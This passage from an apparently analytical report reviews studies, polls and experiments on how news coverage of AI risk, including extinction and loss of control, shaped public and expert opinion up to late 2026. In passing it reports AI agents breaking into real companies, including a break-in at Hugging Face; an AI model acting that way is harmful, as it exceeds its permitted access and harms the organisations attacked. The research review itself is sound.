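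The figure for loss of control is less reliable than the one for optimism because it depends on only 231 mentions in 30 years, fewer than eight a year. To get enough data, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had ticked the box. They tested this rule by checking paragraphs labelled as expressing worry about military uses of AI. With one vote, 81% of the labelled paragraphs expressed that worry. Requiring two votes removed all the errors but missed about 40% of the genuine cases. If the same held for loss of control, about one mention in five was a mistake. Such mistakes would produce a false trend only if they had become more common over time. Fast and Horvitz also found a similar rise in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015.

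The study's definition of the worry about loss of control is a bigger problem for anyone interested in the argument, because its examples were Skynet from *The Terminator* and the film *Ex Machina*. A paragraph that joked about killer robots could therefore count for as much as one that summarised Nick Bostrom's argument.

### Other counts from before ChatGPT

Later studies of the same years mostly agree about the tone. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews them and reports that a majority found positive coverage overall, with the most positive coverage in business, healthcare and education. The studies it reviews include *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019). Garvey and Maskal (2020) used software to score the tone of *New York Times* coverage from 1956 to 2018, and of a much wider range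 of outlets over three months in 2017 and 2018. They found no negative bias in either. Biały and colleagues report that Garvey and Maskal also found inequality, surveillance and bias becoming more prominent in stories that still promoted the technology.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analysed 3,098 articles published over 11 years by four British and American outlets. Unlike studies that found a steady tone, they found that coverage gradually became more negative during the 2010s. One reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles, so his interests could have affected the result.

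The studies' agreement is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Six of the most comprehensive ones, including those by Chuan and colleagues and by Fast and Horvitz, took their articles mainly from the *New York Times*, and studies of the same newspaper will tend to produce similar findings.

The simplest programs for scoring tone look up each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and add up the results. Such a program might score the invented sentence "An AI brilliant enough to cure cancer could kill us all" as neutral, because "brilliant" and "cure" offset "cancer" and "kill". More sophisticated programs avoid some of these mistakes, but Ryazanov and colleagues complain that studies such as Garvey and Maskal's often use methods so opaque that nobody can tell why a text got its score.

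Nearly every study finds a sharp rise in the volume of AI coverage starting between 2014 and 2016. Brantner and Saurwein found that about 40% of mentions of AI in Austrian media from 1991 to 2018 appeared in the final year. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk was low before 2016, and that the subject kept a steady place in the newspaper from then until the end of 2025. Because that study is about share prices, the risks it covers are probably closer to lawsuits than to human extinction.

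### The year around ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. They deliberately left out the *New York Times*. The articles cover the six months before and the six months after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although they call it tenfold in their abstract.

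The researchers used software based on frame semantics to find out what the articles said about AI. A semantic frame, which is much narrower than the frames Entman described, is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, together with the roles in it. The word "warn", for example, implies someone who warns and something to be warned about. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the software labels "warning" as an instance of the Warning frame, "artists" as the speaker and "against using AI-generated images" as the topic. This method can distinguish a program that warns drivers about ice from an engineer who warns about a program, whereas a tone score may not. The researchers ran the software on all 49,120 sentences that named AI and found 420,155 frames.

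The Warning frame appeared 37 times before ChatGPT and 845 times after, mostly because AI coverage grew overall. As a share of all frames, warnings roughly tripled, from about 8 in every 10,000 to about 23. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame, a group that includes weapons, theft and military matters, grew much less, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

A warning is not always about extinction, as the artists in the example show, so two of the researchers read 400 of the danger sentences themselves, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. In the rest of the earlier sentences, AI was often a remedy, or the sentence was neutral. Specific abuses, such as fraud and exam cheating, seem to have contributed most to the change.

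The next largest contribution came from sentences that mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without naming any. One reader put these at 13% of the danger sentences before ChatGPT and 28% after it, and the other at 16% and 30.5%. Reporters who keep a warning's conclusion and drop its reasons would produce sentences like these. Someone who reads that experts worry about "AI risks" cannot tell whether the experts mean scam emails or human extinction. But the researchers looked only at single sentences that named AI, so the next sentence may sometimes have explained the risk.

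Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in their data came from the first six months, and the five Indian sites also published very little about AI before ChatGPT. Part of the change may therefore come from these outlets covering AI more, rather than from a change of tone at outlets that already covered it. The researchers also found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. The pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google all came in the months after ChatGPT's release, and may explain some of the change. The data end on 31 May 2023, a day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, so they miss nearly all of the coverage it received.

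The newspapers that Ryazanov and colleagues left out seem to have been sceptical of AI rather than frightened of it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found the coverage more critical of AI than people who accuse journalists of hype had assumed.

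### Which risks, in which countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, come closest to measuring how much of the coverage of AI danger concerned extinction, which counts of danger in general do not show. They started from links to more than a million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept only national news outlets and dropped pages they could not open, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used the language model GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles as reporting harm from AI, briefly summarize each harm, and sort the summaries into categories that two of the researchers had developed by hand from 1,060 examples.

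| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, help with weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

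About 1,180 articles covered existential risk, which is 7.2% of the articles that reported harm but only 2.8% of all the AI articles the researchers could open. They conclude that the press was more concerned with harms people could already see.

GPT-4o was not very good at labelling the coverage. It scored 0.60 on the researchers' test, where 1 would mean that it found every case and made no mistakes. The researchers kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases, but when they checked its labels, about 15% were plainly wrong. Given these errors, existential risk could easily make up 5% or 10% of the coverage of harm, though it is very unlikely to make up half.

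Coverage of existential risk was highest in outlets in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, compared with 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. The researchers also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harm and left-leaning ones in 6.8%, while outlets rated as least biased reported less of nearly every kind of risk. The 23.1% figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania probably means very little, because it may come from only 13 articles. Three articles out of 13 would give 23.1%, and eight would give the 61.5% that the same outlets had for societal risks.

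*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, published by the same three researchers in July 2025, covers the same months in six countries. It draws on the same database, so some of the articles are the same. This time the researchers used an existing list of seven risk categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and GPT-4o did much better, scoring 0.90 on a test of 300 examples. The national differences were large. Inequality, economic damage and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of South African articles on AI's harms but 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse by people such as criminals and propagandists came up more in Australia (38.6%) and Britain (38.0%) than in the United States (31.1%).

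The list improved the score, but it has no category for extinction. It groups extinction with ordinary unreliability under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20% of the American articles. In the examples Allaham and colleagues read, left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about human extinction.

The same problem affects another of their results. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 24.9% of left-leaning outlets' articles, but this count of topics treats very different stories as coverage of the same risk. The right-leaning outlets were complaining about a Google AI that pictured America's founding fathers as people of colour. The left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on police who arrested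 a woman eight months pregnant after a false facial recognition match.

### Counts that reach 2025 and 2026

The most recent studies are narrower. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of 498 hand-coded Danish articles about AI in companies were positive and 32% were neutral. Stories about companies that adopt AI tend to be positive because companies are keener to talk about projects that work. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen's *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found a cautious tone in three prominent American dailies, and more interest in present uses than in speculation about the future. The tone was more positive in stories where only developers or sellers talked about their own tools. This is evidence that the choice of source affects the story, although companies may also attract softer stories to begin with.

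*The Many Morals of AI* (October 2026) compares regions and finds that North American news stresses caution more than innovation or collaboration. It warns against mistaking this for a global consensus about AI. Allaham and colleagues found that stories about existential risk made up a slightly smaller share of coverage in North America than the world average, so the caution in North American news seems to be mostly about other concerns.

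CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) is the broadest study, with 6,006 articles from 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. CARMA says the press had begun to treat AI as strategic infrastructure rather than a productivity tool. The sample averages two articles per outlet per month, which must be a small share of what most of them published on AI, so it can't show how much AI coverage grew. It also ends ten weeks before Jacob Coxon's resignation.

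### Alarmist or promotional?

Critics accuse the press both of scaring people about AI and of advertising it, and there is evidence for each accusation. Roe and Perkins found that 37% of British headlines about AI in early 2023 were about danger. But Nielsen cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors of 30 studies, which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of the research.

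The two sides mostly measured different things. Roe and Perkins counted headlines in one country, during the five months when warnings were most in the news. The studies in the review mostly counted whole articles, many of them from before ChatGPT, and the average article about AI is something like a report on a bank's new software. Roe and Perkins also counted job losses as a danger, while another study might count the articles under those headlines as economic stories.

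The mix of articles a site publishes can also differ from the mix people read. In an invented example, a website publishes 100 articles about AI. Three warn of extinction and get 50,000 readers each, while the other 97 get 1,000 each. The warnings are 3% of the articles but 61% of what is read. One critic could correctly say that the site is full of product news, and another that its readers mostly get warnings of extinction. None of the studies described here weighted articles by readership, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

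Some articles are also both alarmist and promotional. When a chief executive says that his company's next model might be powerful enough to endanger everyone, a tone score might be negative, positive or neutral, depending on which words the reporter quotes. The score could not show that the reporter never asked why a powerful model would do any harm. To detect a missing argument, researchers have to list its steps and check each article for them. Joe Carlsmith's six steps would be suitable. None of these studies did this, so the claim that newspapers usually leave out the step about power still depends on examples.

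### Did extinction push out other harms?

People who make the distraction claim often mean, among other things, that stories about extinction take up space that stories about immediate harms would have had. A subject's share of the news can't show whether this happened, because the share can fall while the number of stories rises. For example, Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, sentences describing AI as thinking or speaking fell from 3.2% to 2.3% of the sentences about AI, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011. An ordinary newspaper reader was therefore far more likely to come across one.

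The total number of AI stories grew by a factor of 6.4 in that study, so the number about immediate harms would have fallen only if their share of coverage had dropped by more than about 84%. Even if warnings of extinction had halved that share, there would have been about three times as many stories about immediate harms as before.

The researchers' figures suggest that warnings of extinction did not displace much coverage of fraud or bias. Articles that mentioned some danger rose from about 300 to about 2,260. Those that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, rose from 15 to 100, and their share of coverage stayed at about 1.9%. Even if each of the 85 additional articles had displaced one about fraud or bias, the loss would be tiny next to the increase of almost 2,000 in articles mentioning danger. However, many warnings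 of extinction never use the term "artificial general intelligence", so the true number of such stories was probably higher.

The figures from Allaham and colleagues also suggest that coverage of existential risk could have displaced little coverage of other risks. Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 of their articles on harm. If every one of those had replaced an article on another risk, the other risks would have lost about 7% of their coverage. Even that estimate is too high, because the six shares in the table add up to 115%, so many articles reported more than one kind of harm. An article that covers both Hinton's fears and deepfakes might give deepfakes a few fewer paragraphs, but it still covers them.

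The warnings may even have brought their critics some attention. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, although searches for autonomous weapons fell. Emily Bender and other prominent critics of the industry also gained Twitter followers faster around that time. Reporters who cover a warning usually want someone to disagree with it, and the people who called it a distraction were an obvious choice. But public interest in AI was growing for many other reasons, and search data doesn't measure news coverage.

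None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Perhaps newspapers would have printed 2,500 articles about AI's dangers instead of 2,260, and more of them would have been about wrongful arrests. For a better test, researchers could follow the same outlets week by week and check whether they ran fewer stories about immediate harms just after a big warning than earlier weeks would predict. They would have to allow for other AI news around the same time, such as the release of GPT-4 eight days before the pause letter.

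Displacement is most likely where space or reporting time is fixed. A website can always add another article, but a front page or a half-hour news programme can't grow, and an investigative reporter who spends a month on one subject has no time for another. When ABC and NBC led their evening news with the AI warnings on 14 September 2026, some other story lost its place. That story could have been about facial recognition, but it probably wasn't about AI at all, since most of the news on any evening isn't.

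## What coverage did to public opinion

More Americans worried about AI in 2026 than in 2021, but polls can't show by themselves how much of that rise came from news coverage. In the same years newspapers printed many more stories about AI, millions of people tried chatbots, and AI agents broke into real companies. Any of these could have raised the worry. They also affected one another, because a popular product gets news coverage, which leads more people to try it.

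It is also hard to separate the effect of an event from the effect of its coverage. Hardly anyone outside the companies involved saw the break-in at Hugging Face, so any effect it had on public opinion came through news reports and social media. Critics of the press usually make a narrower claim, that readers would hold different opinions if editors had chosen other headlines, sources or subjects. Testing that claim requires similar groups of people who saw different coverage, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

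### A question repeated since 2021

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers considerably, so only a question repeated word for word can show a trend. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeated one such question since 2021, asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The latest answers, from 3,488 adults in June 2026, are in Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025) gives the previous year's result, and Tynes, in *Pew*, gives the earlier figures for young adults.

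| Answer | Earlier surveys | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, all adults | 37% (2021), 50% (2025) | 52% |
| More concerned than excited, under 30 | 31% (2021), 47% (2025) | 55% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs within 20 years, all adults | 64% (2024) | 71% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs within 20 years, under 30 | 61% (2024) | 73% |

The series starts six years after the open letter of January 2015, so it can't show how the first warnings affected public opinion. It also doesn't show what people are concerned about, because someone who fears losing her job and someone who fears extinction would give the same answer. Pew Research Center notes that job loss was already one of the top reasons for concern in 2021.

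Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise in concern came in the first two years. ChatGPT's release and the warnings of spring 2023 both fell in that period, so the timing is equally consistent with either having caused the rise. Concern in this group then rose little, although the warnings continued. Most of the people such warnings could worry may already have been worried, or the warnings may never have had much effect.

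Concern about AI kept rising among adults under 30, who use it more than older people do. The share of them who expect AI to destroy jobs rose by 12 percentage points in two years. Fear for their own careers explains the rising concern at least as well as fear of extinction does. Newspapers may also have contributed to the fear about careers, since job loss is one of the harms they report most.

In 2025, most Americans thought people were either describing AI's importance accurately or understating it. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought people had made AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is, 36% thought the descriptions were about right, and 21% thought people had made it out to be a bigger deal. These answers don't show how many people thought AI was dangerous, since a person can think AI is a very big deal because it will cure diseases.

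### Polls after the resignation of Jacob Coxon

Pew's interviews ended ten weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off the wave of coverage in September 2026. CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, during heavy television coverage of the subject. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and more wanted to slow it down.

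Two more polls followed in October. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports on one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In the other, for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, the pollster Ipsos asked about particular dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a "high risk" of each:

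| Danger | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The 33% who see a high risk of extinction are a large share of the population, but "high risk" has no fixed meaning, and someone who puts the chance at 5% might reasonably call that high. We can't tell how much of the 33% the September coverage produced without answers to the same question from the summer. Pew's question about concern and excitement can't fill that gap because it measures something else.

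The order of the answers is more informative than their size. After several weeks of heavy news coverage of extinction, about twice as many people saw a high risk to jobs as to human survival. This is not the result one would expect if fear of extinction had displaced other worries. Hacking may have come first because the break-ins had been in the news, or because people have worried about hackers for decades.

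Democrats (40%) were more likely than Republicans (24%) to see a high risk of extinction. President Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and some Fox hosts had mocked them, so the gap could come from coverage, from loyalty to the president, or from a difference that existed before either. CBS had found in mid-September that views of AI didn't closely follow party, but the two polls asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether the parties moved apart in between.

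Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its October poll, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job on Interstate 35. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to that.

### People who follow the news and people who watch science fiction

Some researchers have asked whether people who see more coverage hold different opinions. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 British adults well before ChatGPT. They showed those who had heard of AI eight common ideas about its future, four hopeful and four fearful. For each idea, they asked respondents whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, how it made them feel, and whether it was likely to come true.

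The idea closest to the argument for AI danger was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". About 44% of people had heard of it, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited by it. On a ten-point scale, 30% rated it likely to come true and 16% unlikely. More people (55%) had heard the idea that machines might replace humans in jobs and relationships, and slightly more (51%) were concerned about it.

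The four ideas that most people had come across were also the four that most people thought likely. This could be because repetition in the media made the ideas believable, because reporters wrote mostly about plausible ideas, or because people remembered the ideas they already believed. Cave and colleagues described opinion at one moment and didn't try to separate these explanations. Their survey does show that, years before the warnings of 2023, almost half of the British people who had heard of AI were familiar with the idea of machines overpowering people.

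Interviewing the same people twice makes it easier to study cause and effect. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned the 1,936 Americans from the experiment on Terminator pictures in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They asked how often people followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about technology. Then they checked whose support for AI had changed, allowing for age, education, politics and other differences.

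People who followed technology news became more favourable to AI. The gap between those who followed it nearly every day and those who hardly followed it was 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4. During the study, 55% of the AI stories in a sample from leading American newspapers and broadcasters presented the technology as progress and 33% presented it as a danger, so readers' opinions moved in the same direction as most of the coverage. Watching science fiction made no difference by itself.

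Two combinations did make a difference. Science fiction fans who also followed technology news were more favourable than news followers who watched no science fiction. But fans who often talked about technology were much less favourable than fans who never did. The researchers suspect that frightening films are more interesting to talk about than reassuring ones. All the combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes, so neither finding should carry much weight.

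Respondents also gave the first thing that came to mind about AI. Nearly half gave a neutral answer such as "robots" or "computers". Fearful answers (13%) were more common than hopeful ones (9%), whereas the news was more often hopeful than fearful. The end of the world or a takeover by machines came up in the answers of 56 people, about 3%. People who followed technology news were more likely than others to give fearful answers, and also more likely to give hopeful ones. They seem to have picked up ready-made opinions of both kinds from what they read.

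Brewer and colleagues couldn't rule out that something other than news coverage made the news followers like AI more. People who read about technology every day tend to like gadgets, and they might have become keener on AI in those six months without reading about it. Asking the same people twice reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it accounts only for how much each of them liked AI at the start.

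### A small experiment on students

Only an experiment that randomly assigns what people read can deal with that problem properly. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the 251 studies in their review relied on ordinary surveys, and that almost none of the studies that collected data covered artificial general intelligence.

For her master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a *New York Times* article on emotion-recognition software into four versions. One described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who show signs of depression. A third contained both and a fourth neither. She randomly assigned the versions to 176 students, who then answered questions about their feelings and opinions.

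Reading about only the benefits or only the dangers had no clear effect. Students who read about both felt more hopeful and enthusiastic, but this was one positive result among about a dozen outcomes, and testing that many will often produce one by chance. The frightening version was about privacy and didn't mention extinction or loss of control. With about 44 students per version, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

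### Headlines about extinction

The largest test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists in Zurich. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

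The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines on a single subject, which was catastrophe, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between groups would come from the subject rather than a newspaper's tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

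The table gives the average difference in ratings between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. A plus sign means the headlines raised the rating.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1–5 scale) | | +0.25 (1–5), +0.31 (1–10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1–5) | | +0.12 (1–5), +0.14 (1–10) |
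| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

The extinction headlines probably made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the size of the effect depends on how one asks. On the five-point scale, the shift was 0.28, or 7% of the range, which is quite a lot for a minute or two of reading. On the ten-point scale, it was only about 3% of the range and could have been chance.

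Six of the seven differences in the lower three rows, which cover immediate harms, are positive. They should have been negative if extinction had distracted people from those harms. In February the extinction headlines clearly raised the belief that AI can cause immediate harms, perhaps because alarm about one danger spilled over to others. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

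The exception is the −0.42 from May. After reading about extinction, people thought that harms such as bias would matter less if they happened. The distraction claim predicts this reaction, which is plausible because almost any harm looks minor compared with extinction.

Whether to believe this number depends partly on how many hypotheses the researchers tested. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a result seriously when it is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three would be expected to fall below 0.05 by luck even if no headline had affected anyone. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards, and the one for −0.42 rose from nearly zero to 0.051, just above the usual limit.

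The difference between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 is unimportant, so the adjustment is a poor reason to dismiss the May result. The June experiment is a better reason, because it used the same question and found a difference of +0.11. Judging from its p-value of 0.45, the true effect in June was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as May's. The June measure was also steadier, because participants rated every statement about immediate harms, while in May each rated one picked at random. A simple average of the two results is about −0.16, or less than 2% of the scale, and a small effect of this kind remains possible.

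The study has other limits. The participants came from an online panel that does paid surveys, and the researchers balanced them by gender and politics but did not make them representative of the country. People who rate each danger separately can also worry more about all of them, but someone with one evening a week for politics has to choose among them. The first two experiments included rankings, which force such a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

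An experiment on readers also cannot show whether a newspaper ran a story about extinction in place of one about a wrongful arrest. Hoes and Gilardi's participants all answered questions that reminded them of immediate harms, a reminder that readers do not get when their newspaper never mentions the arrest. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about everything else, but they do not test whether extinction stories take space from stories about immediate harms.

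### An hour of the full argument

Five headlines contain little of the argument for AI danger. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard much more of it from Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand, including that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions.

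In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median makes the evening seem more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so it can jump by 20 points when a few people move from one range to the next. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

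There was no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Some people may have raised their estimates to be polite after an hour with a persuasive author, though the survey was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of them put the risk at about even or higher before Soares spoke. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the result is too high.

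The change in opinion varied with how much people had already heard about the argument. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their answers and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. People who had heard a great deal rose by 3 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none went up and two went down. The content of the argument probably caused some of the rise, since politeness alone should have moved the well-informed as much, although newcomers may be easier to sway in every respect.

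It is unclear whether the full argument persuades people better than a headline does. The Harvard average moved by about 6% of the scale, roughly as much as the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment. But one audience was already worried while the other was a general panel, and the Harvard figure was a probability, while the experiment's ratings were of AI's capabilities. A proper comparison would give randomly chosen readers a headline, a headline with a famous name, or the full argument, and then ask them all the same questions. It could also ask them to explain why a machine might do harm, because readers can accept a conclusion without learning any reason for it.

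### Belief, priority and action

Coverage could change whether people believe AI might cause extinction, how urgent they consider the risk, or whether they act on it, without changing the other two. Someone can believe in the risk and still rank it below the price of housing, or consider it urgent and do nothing. Polls therefore give very different impressions depending on which of the three the pollster asked about.

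Most people agree when pollsters suggest that the danger should be a priority. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, in which 70% agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction from that May. In the Associated Press poll of October 2026, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, so the two concerns again appeared together. Only a third saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll the same month, but people can want AI kept under human control without expecting a catastrophe.

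Few people bring up AI unprompted when asked about important problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, in which unprompted answers placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. According to agenda-setting research, years of heavy coverage should make a subject seem more important. Coverage of AI had grown enormously since 2022, but by this measure it had not yet brought AI near the top. The survey took place more than a year before the wave of September 2026, which may have changed that.

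Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which warnings people thought would make them act. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a politician. Messages about jobs scored best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

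This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how strong any of them is. A message about jobs would rank above one about extinction whether the two got 3% and 2% of readers to sign a petition or 60% and 40%. The researchers also measured what people expected to do, and people are often wrong about that. In the focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

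Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. The average for mental health was low mostly because of one odd line about AI being "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the average was neutral. A better sentence about extinction might have brought that theme's average to neutral too.

Trippenbach and Scala have a stake in the answer. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and their article recommends a campaign strategy built on everyday harms. But they also accept the argument for AI danger, and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They would presumably have been glad to find that extinction messages worked, which makes the result a little more believable.

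Their explanation for it is weaker. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they have never experienced. All three ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on warnings about AI. A simpler possibility is that people think they can do less about extinction than about a chatbot that talks to their children.

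Web searches at least record something people did. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, and barely moved during Britain's AI summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. This suggests that a story about one identifiable victim leads more people to look for a remedy than a warning of danger to everyone does. Searching takes little effort, though, and some of the searches come from journalists and students.

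By the autumn of 2026 the clearest political activity was about data centres, which had become an issue in major election races. About two thirds of Americans opposed building new ones. Some opponents may have feared that AI could cause extinction, but others may have objected to the electricity and water data centres use, or to how they look.

### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi questioned people right after they saw the headlines, and Kestin and Soares did so at the end of the evening. Neither pair followed up. Brewer and colleagues questioned people again after six months, but they studied general news habits, so their results can't show how long any particular story affects a reader.

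This gap matters when applying the experiments to real newspapers. Suppose that a set of headlines raises a reader's rating by 0.28 and that half of any effect wears off each week. For a reader who sees the headlines once, the increase falls to about 0.02 after a month. For a reader who sees a similar set every week, with each set adding the same amount, the increase approaches 0.56, twice the effect in the experiment. But if repetition makes people less responsive, the weekly reader may end up no more worried than the occasional one.

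Pew found that concern among people over 30 had risen by 2023 and then stayed up, a small clue that whatever caused the rise either lasted or kept being renewed. Researchers could learn more from what happened in September 2026 by asking the participants in the CBS, Associated Press and ABC polls the same questions again in the spring of 2027, with identical wording, along with how much news about AI they had seen in between.

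## What coverage did to expert opinion

AI researchers follow the news like everyone else, but they can also try AI systems, and they have more to lose if their field's reputation suffers. Coverage of AI danger might introduce them to new arguments, or embarrass them so that they avoid the subject. It might also bring in money and colleagues and make the subject respectable. Embarrassment and money have opposite effects on researchers' interest, so a survey could find no change in opinion because two large effects cancelled out.

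In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (2017), Matthew Rahtz, a master's student in Zurich, describes media coverage making him more worried about AI in general but less concerned about autonomous weapons. He took up AI "unequivocally excited", until the worries of economists, philosophers and the mass media "gradually seeped into" him. Yet hyperbole about killer robots had long kept him from taking autonomous weapons seriously, because the articles never mentioned the danger of an arms race. He feared that researchers would come to see work on long-term risk as silly, and hoped that grants would signal that it was credible. Few researchers have described the effect of news coverage on their own views so plainly, but Rahtz is only one student, and an unusually interested one.

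### Arguing with the press version

In November 2014 the online magazine Edge published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The magazine's editor said Lanier had visited him with news reports about Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking on his mind, and had then talked for an hour.

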